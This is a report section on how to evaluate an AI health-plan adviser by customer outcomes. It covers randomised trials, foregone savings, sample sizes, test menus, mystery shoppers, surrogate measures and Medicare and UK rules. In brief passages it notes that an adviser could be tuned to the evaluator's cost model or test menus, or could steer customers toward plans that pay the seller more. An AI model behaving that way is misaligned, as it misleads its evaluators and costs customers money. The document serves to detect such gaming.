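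## How to build an evaluation based on outcomes

The Medicare exchange that Gruber and colleagues studied gave its software to every agent at once, so the researchers had to estimate what customers would have chosen without it. In a new evaluation, evaluators can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who is offered the adviser. Before they do, they have to decide what to estimate, and for health plans the most useful quantity is the average reduction in foregone savings from offering people the adviser.

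Suppose an employer randomly assigns its staff to three groups. The first gets no help, the second starts in a good default plan, and the third gets an AI adviser. Forgone savings average $900 a year in the first group, $450 in the second and $600 in the third. Offering the adviser saves an average of $300 per person a year compared with no help, but the default saves $150 more. An employer that can set a default therefore needs to compare the adviser with the default as well as with no help.

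When people are assigned to groups at random, the cheapest suitable plan costs about the same on average in each group, so it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one group's average foregone savings from another's. The $300 is therefore the difference between the groups in the average expected cost of the plans people chose. An evaluator who is wrong about which plan is cheapest can still measure the adviser's effect correctly, as long as the prices of the chosen plans are right. Comparing choices with the cheapest plan also shows how much money people are still losing, and it removes much of the variation between healthy and sick people. If the plans differ a lot in risk, the evaluator can use risk-adjusted cost instead, after removing dominated plans.

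### Offering the adviser at random

An evaluator can't stop people in a comparison group from opening ChatGPT. But an employer can randomly choose which employees get a link to a particular adviser, perhaps one that already has the company's plans loaded. The difference in outcomes between the two groups is the effect of the offer. Because the comparison includes people who ignored the link, the employer can use it to predict the effect of offering the adviser to everyone.

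Someone deciding whether to use the adviser would rather know its effect on users. The evaluator can calculate this as

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ (share using it with the offer − share using it without)

In the Palo Alto trial, 81% of the people offered software with recommendations used it, and nobody in the control group could. The saving of $94 per person offered the software was therefore $94 ÷ 0.81, or $116, per user. Some people in a comparison group will use a public chatbot anyway, so the saving has to be divided by the increase in use. If an invitation raises use from 10% to 50% and saves $120 per person invited, the effect is $120 ÷ 0.4, or $300, per extra user. This figure applies only to people who used the chatbot because of the invitation. The 10% who would have used it anyway may be keener shoppers with less to gain.

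The calculation assumes that the invitation affects choices only by getting people to use the adviser. But an invitation that mentions the enrolment deadline could also prompt some people to compare plans on their own. If the reminder accounts for $20 of the $120, the adviser's effect per extra user is $250 instead of $300. The evaluator can avoid this problem by sending everyone the same reminder and including the link to the adviser in only half of the messages. The calculation also assumes that the invitation doesn't make anyone less likely to use the adviser.

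Users can also distort the results by passing the advice on to colleagues. If a user tells a colleague in the comparison group to take plan A, that group's choices improve too, and the adviser looks less useful than it is. Randomising whole offices instead of individuals reduces this effect, but it requires more people because colleagues in one office tend to make similar choices.

The evaluator should take people's choices from enrolment records where possible. The Palo Alto medical group knew its patients' prescriptions but not their drug plans, so Bundorf and colleagues had to ask the patients. Some people's answers were inconsistent, so the team counted someone as having switched only if she both named a different plan and said that she had switched. About 22% of participants didn't answer the final survey. Response rates were similar in the three groups, so the comparison is still fair,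 but those who answered were 9 percentage points less likely to be non-white than those who didn't. The results are therefore less informative about non-white patients, who the team predicted would gain more from the software.

### What to measure

The evaluation needs several measures, because each one misses some kinds of harm and a company could improve its score on any one of them without helping customers.

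| Measure | What it assumes | When it arrives | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated-choice rate | The evaluator knows every difference between the plans that people care about | When enrolment closes | Recommend poor plans that have one trivial advantage |
| Foregone savings | The cost estimates are right, and the list of suitable plans is fair | When enrolment closes | Tune the adviser to the evaluator's cost model |
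| Realised cost | The groups are large enough for luck to average out, and low spending doesn't mean skipped care | A year or more later | Favour plans that discourage people from seeing a doctor |
| Later switching | People notice that a plan is bad and can leave it | At the next enrolment period | Make leaving difficult, or stop reminding people that they can |
| Complaints | People recognise the harm and know where to report it | After someone notices a problem, if anyone does | Make complaining difficult, or settle complaints privately |

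For example, an insurer could add a $20 gym voucher to plan B. Plan B would no longer be dominated, because it would offer something plan A lacks, but its buyers would still lose at least $230. The dominated-choice rate would fall to zero, while foregone savings would hardly change. An evaluator should therefore use foregone savings as the main measure and the dominated-choice rate as a check that doesn't depend on predicting anyone's medical bills.

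Plan switching is a slow measure of outcomes in Medicare because Medicare Advantage members normally can't switch between April 1 and December 31 unless they qualify for an exception (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). CMS proposed making it easier to switch when a member's doctor leaves the plan's network during the year, but KFF's *Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program Enhance Some Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that the agency left this out of its final rule. A member whose doctor leaves the network in May may therefore count as retained for the rest of the year.

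Complaints reveal misconduct better than they reveal poor choices, because someone in a dominated plan has no reason to complain about a loss she doesn't know about. CMS received 15,497 complaints about Medicare marketing in 2020 and 39,617 in the first eleven months of 2021, according to figures quoted by the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026). CMS also reviewed recorded sales calls and found that many people were confused about who they were speaking to and which plans the seller represented. An evaluator should investigate such a rise in complaints, but an increase in marketing could cause it even if sellers' conduct hadn't worsened.

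### How many people a trial needs

With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Researchers often want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. For that, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n per group = 15.7 × variance ÷ effect²

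Suppose the standard deviation is $1,200 for foregone savings and $6,000 for realised costs. These figures are illustrative, and an evaluator should replace them with figures from the previous year's records. The table shows how many people each group needs if the adviser saves its users $300 and nobody in the comparison group uses it.

| Outcome | Everyone offered the adviser uses it | 40% use it |
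|---|---|---|
| Foregone savings | About 250 | About 1,600 |
| Realised cost | About 6,300 | About 39,000 |

A trial that measures realised cost needs 25 times as many people because the standard deviation is five times as large and the required sample size grows with its square. The trial also needs about six times as many people if only 40% of those offered the adviser use it, because the average effect of the offer falls from $300 to $120. An evaluator may therefore save money by making the adviser easier to open before recruiting more people.

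Comparing the adviser with a good default takes more people, because the gap is likely to be smaller. Detecting a $100 difference in forgone savings would take about 2,300 people in each group. A trial with 250 in each group would probably find no clear difference, but that wouldn't prove the adviser is as good as the default.

A few very large losses can also distort an average. Changes in expected cost were so uneven that Bundorf and colleagues left out the highest and lowest 1%. That makes the estimate steadier, but it could hide an adviser's worst mistakes, such as putting someone in a plan that excludes her cancer drug. The evaluator should report the result with and without those extremes and examine the largest losses one by one.

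### Planting a dominated option

A trial with real customers takes months, and a bad adviser could harm them. The evaluator should therefore begin with invented customers and test menus that include a planted dominated option. To make one, the evaluator can copy a real plan, lower the deductible by $400 and raise the premium by $500. Even if the plan charges coinsurance, the lower deductible can't save more than $400, so the copy is worse whatever happens. If the customer pays premiums from untaxed wages and medical bills from taxed ones, the premium has to rise by more, for example by over $533 at a 25% tax rate.

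The evaluator should vary the prices and plan names so that the model can't rely on examples it has seen. An adviser that always recommended the highest deductible would do well on menus where the low-deductible plan is dominated, so the evaluator should also include menus where that advice fails. On one, the low-deductible plan should be the better buy. On another, the cheap plan should exclude the customer's doctor. A third should have no dominated plan, so that a good adviser has to ask how the customer feels about risk.

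An adviser that makes no mistakes in 300 separate attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, because an adviser with that rate would get through 300 attempts without a mistake about 5% of the time. At that rate, an adviser that gave one recommendation to each of a million users would give about 10,000 bad ones.

The evaluator should not plant dominated options in menus that real people use, since some people would choose them. A trial at an employer that already offers a dominated plan can measure the same mistake.

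### Sending in mystery shoppers

Tests of the underlying model can miss faults in the product that customers use, which may include a seller's instructions, an outdated list of plans or a form with the wrong questions. Mystery shoppers can test the whole product. Each shopper gets a full set of facts about an invented customer but opens with a short request, such as "I want a plan with a low deductible." The shopper reveals the customer's prescriptions, doctors and savings only if the adviser asks about them. The evaluator can then score the adviser's questions as well as its recommendation.

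CMS already uses mystery shoppers to check human sellers. JD Supra's *CMS Heightens Oversight of TPMO Marketing Programs, Restricts TV Advertisements* reports that CMS staff called numbers from television advertisements, mailings and internet searches. In more than 80% of the calls they reviewed, agents failed to give the necessary information or fell short in some other way. (A TPMO is a third-party marketing organisation, such as a broker or a call centre.) This result measures whether agents followed the rules. A mystery shopper could also record which plan the agent recommended, so that the evaluator could calculate what it would cost.

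ThinkAdvisor reports a CMS estimate that 100,000 agents and brokers sell Medicare plans, so secret shoppers can check only a small share of them. An AI adviser is easier to check, because software can run thousands of scripted customer conversations with it in a day. But a fault in a popular chatbot could affect everyone who uses it, not just one agent's clients.

### Pricing the plans independently

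If the evaluator uses the adviser's own cost estimates, the adviser can appear to save money even when it saves none. Suppose ten plans would each cost a customer $2,500, but the adviser's estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $200. The adviser picks the plan that looks cheapest, which is the one whose cost it underestimates most. On average, that plan will look about $308 cheaper than it is. If the customer switches to it from one of the other plans, the evaluator will, on average, count more than $300 in savings that don't exist.

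A second calculator whose errors are unrelated would show the correct average saving of zero. To keep the errors unrelated, a different team should build it from different data, because two calculators that rely on the same faulty list of drug prices will contain the same errors.

### Checking for a seller's influence

To test whether payments affect the advice, the evaluator can give the adviser the same customer and menu twice, changing only which plan pays the seller more. If the adviser recommends plan B 5% of the time when A pays more and 25% of the time when B pays more, the payment has changed one recommendation in five. If everyone followed the advice, this would cost customers an average of $81 each (20% of $405).

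An outside evaluator often can't change the payments or see the instructions a company has given its chatbot. The next best check is to compare the chatbot's recommendations with what each insurer pays. In Medicare, some of these figures are public, and CMS has asked insurers to volunteer more detail on agents' pay than the rules require, but those that pay the most to influence sales may be the least likely to do so. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Pushing Medicare Advantage on Seniors* (2025), sellers increasingly steer members towards plans that don't meet their needs as companies spend more on marketing and on finding customers. An evaluator should therefore ask about marketing payments and fees for customer leads as well as commissions.

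### Finding out who gains and who loses

An adviser that saves people $300 on average might save high earners $500 and low earners $100, so the evaluator should report results by income and financial literacy. Both should be measured before anyone receives advice, since a good adviser may improve people's answers to a literacy test. The evaluator should report losses as a share of income as well as in dollars, because a $200 loss is 1% of a $20,000 income but 0.2% of a $100,000 income.

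These comparisons need large trials. Each half of the sample gives a less precise estimate than the whole, and the difference between the two estimates includes the uncertainty of both. Detecting a $300 difference between the effects on two equal halves takes four times as many people as detecting a $300 average effect, or about 1,000 per group in the earlier example. With fewer people, the evaluator should report the range of plausible differences rather than conclude that the adviser works equally well for everyone.

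Splitting the results by the plan each person started in also helps. Someone already in the cheapest plan can't save money by switching, so a rise in average cost among these people is a clear sign of harm. That harm may not show up in the overall average if people who started in worse plans saved more.

### Testing again after an update

A trial result applies to the version of the adviser that people used, and the company may replace that version before the trial ends. The evaluator should record which version was used in each conversation and rerun the test menus after every change to the model, the seller's instructions or the list of plans.

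The reruns have to be large enough to catch a problem. The evaluator needs about 590 separate conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 5%. Software can run these conversations cheaply. It also makes sense to keep some menus secret, so that the company can't tune its adviser to them, and write new ones each year when insurers change their prices.

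If the new version recommends the same plans as the old one, the earlier trial is still a reasonable guide to recommendation quality. Uptake could still change, because a friendlier or more forceful version may persuade more people. A company can track this by continuing to withhold the adviser from a small random group of customers.

### Early measures in place of later ones

Some bad advice, such as a recommendation to put a pension in a high-fee fund, does most of its harm over decades, and no company will wait that long for a result. Most experiments at online companies last two weeks or less, according to an industry discussion quoted in *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains how to use several early measures, called surrogates, to estimate an effect on a later outcome.

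The method needs two sets of data. One is a trial that records the early measures but ends before the later outcome. The other is a set of older records that includes both, even if nobody in it used the adviser. The evaluator uses the older records to work out how well the early measures predict the later outcome, then makes the same prediction for each person in the trial. This prediction is the surrogate index:

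index = average later outcome among people with the same early measures and starting characteristics

The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the people offered the adviser and the rest.

Suppose, in an invented example, that an adviser lowers forgone savings by $300 in the first year and raises the share of people who compare plans the next year by 10 percentage points. In an employer's older records, each extra dollar of forgone savings in the first year is associated with $3.50 of extra costs over five years, because many people stay in the same plan. People who compare plans later spend $400 less than those who don't. The estimated five-year saving is 3.5 × $300 + 0.10 × $400, or $1,090 per person. The evaluator takes the weight of each measure from the older records instead of choosing it.

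Athey and colleagues set out three assumptions. First, people in the trial who got the adviser must be comparable to those who didn't, which random offers ensure. Second, the adviser must affect the later outcome only through the early measures. Third, the early measures must predict the later outcome in the trial as they did in the older records. Researchers can't use the two sets of data to test the second assumption, because neither includes both the adviser and the later outcome.

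Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. They hid the later results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, using records from three other sites. The estimates came close to the real nine-year effects. For employment, the standard error was also 35% smaller than with the full results. Matching that precision with the full results would take about 2.4 times as many participants.

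That result is impressive, but it doesn't show that six quarters of data would be enough to judge financial advice. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies. For advice, this would require at least a few trials that follow people for years. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* uses the same kind of check, comparing the method's estimates with results from nine long-running trials in development economics.

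### When early measures mislead

Plan switching shows how the second assumption can fail. Suppose people who switched plans in the past saved an average of $500. If an adviser raised the switching rate by 10 percentage points, an evaluator who measured only switching would credit it with saving $50 per person offered the adviser. But if the adviser moved those people from plan A to plan B, they would lose an average of $405 each, or about $41 per person offered the adviser. The evaluator would miss this loss because the adviser affected costs through which plan people chose, and the evaluator measured only whether they switched.

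The Palo Alto trial had a milder version of this problem. People who switched after using the software with recommendations lowered their expected costs by $595, compared with $485 for those who switched after seeing only the information. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the recommendations may not explain the whole gap. Even so, an evaluator who assigned the same value to every switch would have misjudged the savings per switch for at least one version of the software.

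The third assumption fails when the market changes. For example, Medicare capped patients' out-of-pocket drug costs in 2025, so using earlier records would overstate the long-term harm of choosing a plan with high charges for expensive drugs.

People may use an AI adviser every year, but earlier surrogate methods were designed for short treatments with long-term effects, as *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out. After several good recommendations, a customer might stop checking the adviser's work. She would save time if the advice stayed good, but lose money if a later update made it worse. A trial that lasted one autumn would not measure either effect.

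Expected cost is an early proxy for realised cost. It works well if advice affects later bills only through the plan people choose. It would miss the savings if an adviser also told people to ask for generic drugs, and the harm if it scared them away from the doctor. Foregone savings can therefore be the main outcome of a trial, but the evaluator should still collect later medical and payment records.

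### Who holds the data

Several organizations hold the records such a study needs. Employers and exchanges know which plans were offered and which one each person chose. Insurers have the medical bills, Medicare has its members' drug claims, and the AI company has the conversations. A chatbot company trying to measure forgone savings would usually not know which plans its users bought, and an insurer would not know what the chatbot had told those users.

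An employer or exchange is the easiest place to start because it can make the random offer and see what people choose. It can ask people at the start for permission to link their conversations and later bills to their enrolment records. The evaluator should save the adviser's recommendation separately from the person's choice.

Medicare's rules already produce some of this evidence. CMS requires insurers to ensure that their third-party sellers record all marketing, sales and enrolment calls. A researcher with access to those recordings and the enrolment records could compare what an agent or a voice system recommended with what the customer bought. Morgan Lewis' *Medicare Advantage Agent and Broker Agreements* (2026) reports that in late 2025 CMS proposed reducing the time that companies must keep recordings from ten years to six. The final rule shortened the period. CMS argued that very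 old calls are unlikely to help with current problems. That is reasonable for investigating sellers, but less so for studying the long-term effects of advice.

### What regulators require in the UK

The UK has the more direct rules on outcomes. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) Consumer Duty for financial firms came into force in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for closed ones. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* requires a firm to regularly monitor the outcomes customers get from its products, communications and support. The firm must be able to tell whether its products offer fair value, whether customers have the information they need to decide well, and whether any group is doing worse than another with the same product. If it finds a problem, it must look for the cause and act.

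A bank that gives customers a chatbot would therefore have to monitor what happens to those customers. The maker of a general chatbot probably has no such duty unless it is a regulated firm, even if more people ask its chatbot about their savings.

The duty doesn't require a firm to remove the effects of a product's inherent risks if it reasonably believed that the customer understood and accepted them. This limit is sensible, since a saver whose share fund falls in value may have accepted that risk. But the extra fee on a dominated index fund is not a risk, because she pays it whether the market rises or falls.

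The rules let firms choose their own measures, and many choose poor ones. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a review that included a survey of 56 firms, criticised some firms for treating conversion rates or completed reviews as evidence of good outcomes. Others set targets for complaints and customer retention without explaining why those targets indicated a good result, or agreed on remedies without testing whether they worked.

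One of the FCA's examples of good practice has a similar gap. A firm added a chat service and later used AI to direct customers to the right team. Its average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and the time to resolve a query from four days to under three hours. These figures don't show whether anyone made a better financial decision. Another example is closer to what an evaluation needs. A firm selling high-risk products looked at the applicants it had rejected, found that some marketing partners were sending people without enough income or savings, and stopped working with two of those partners. A firm could use the same method to see whether an AI adviser was sending it unsuitable customers.

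Firms must also report their monitoring results to their boards each year. The FCA reviewed the first reports from 180 firms, and its *Insurance multi-firm review of outcomes monitoring under Consumer Duty* examined 20 larger insurance firms. The rules don't require firms to run a randomised trial or calculate foregone savings, although either would be strong evidence that a firm was meeting the duty.

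### What regulators require of Medicare sellers

The American rules mostly govern how sellers behave. Under *42 C.F.R. § 423.2272*, companies that offer Medicare drug plans must monitor their agents and report any who break CMS's requirements. An agent could follow every rule on disclosure and recording and still recommend the most expensive suitable plan.

Medicare's star ratings measure some outcomes of the plans themselves and affect insurers' bonus payments. But CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) removes 11 measures from the ratings. Those removed starting with the 2029 ratings include complaints, the share of members who choose to leave and the accuracy of drug prices on the Plan Finder, as listed in Reed Smith's *CMS Makes Structural Changes to Star Ratings System for Medicare Advantage*. CMS says that plans score too similarly on the removed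 measures for them to help people choose. Even if so, insurers will have less financial reason to keep those scores high. Any adviser that uses star ratings to rank plans, as the Palo Alto software did, will also need retesting because the ratings will be based on different measures.

The same rule loosens several limits on selling. KFF reports that agents no longer have to wait 48 hours between getting someone's permission to discuss plans and holding a sales meeting. Marketing materials can call a plan the "best" without supporting evidence, although CMS still bans misleading claims. Brokers who represent several insurers must still explain that they don't offer every plan, but can do so later in the call. They no longer have to mention the State Health Insurance Assistance Programs, which offer free, unbiased advice.

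According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026), these marketing changes took effect on October 1, 2026, just before the enrolment period for 2027. If a company launched an adviser that autumn and compared its customers' choices with the previous year's, it would measure the effect of the new marketing rules along with the effect of the adviser. Offering the adviser to randomly chosen customers avoids this problem, because those who get the offer and those who don't choose under the same rules.
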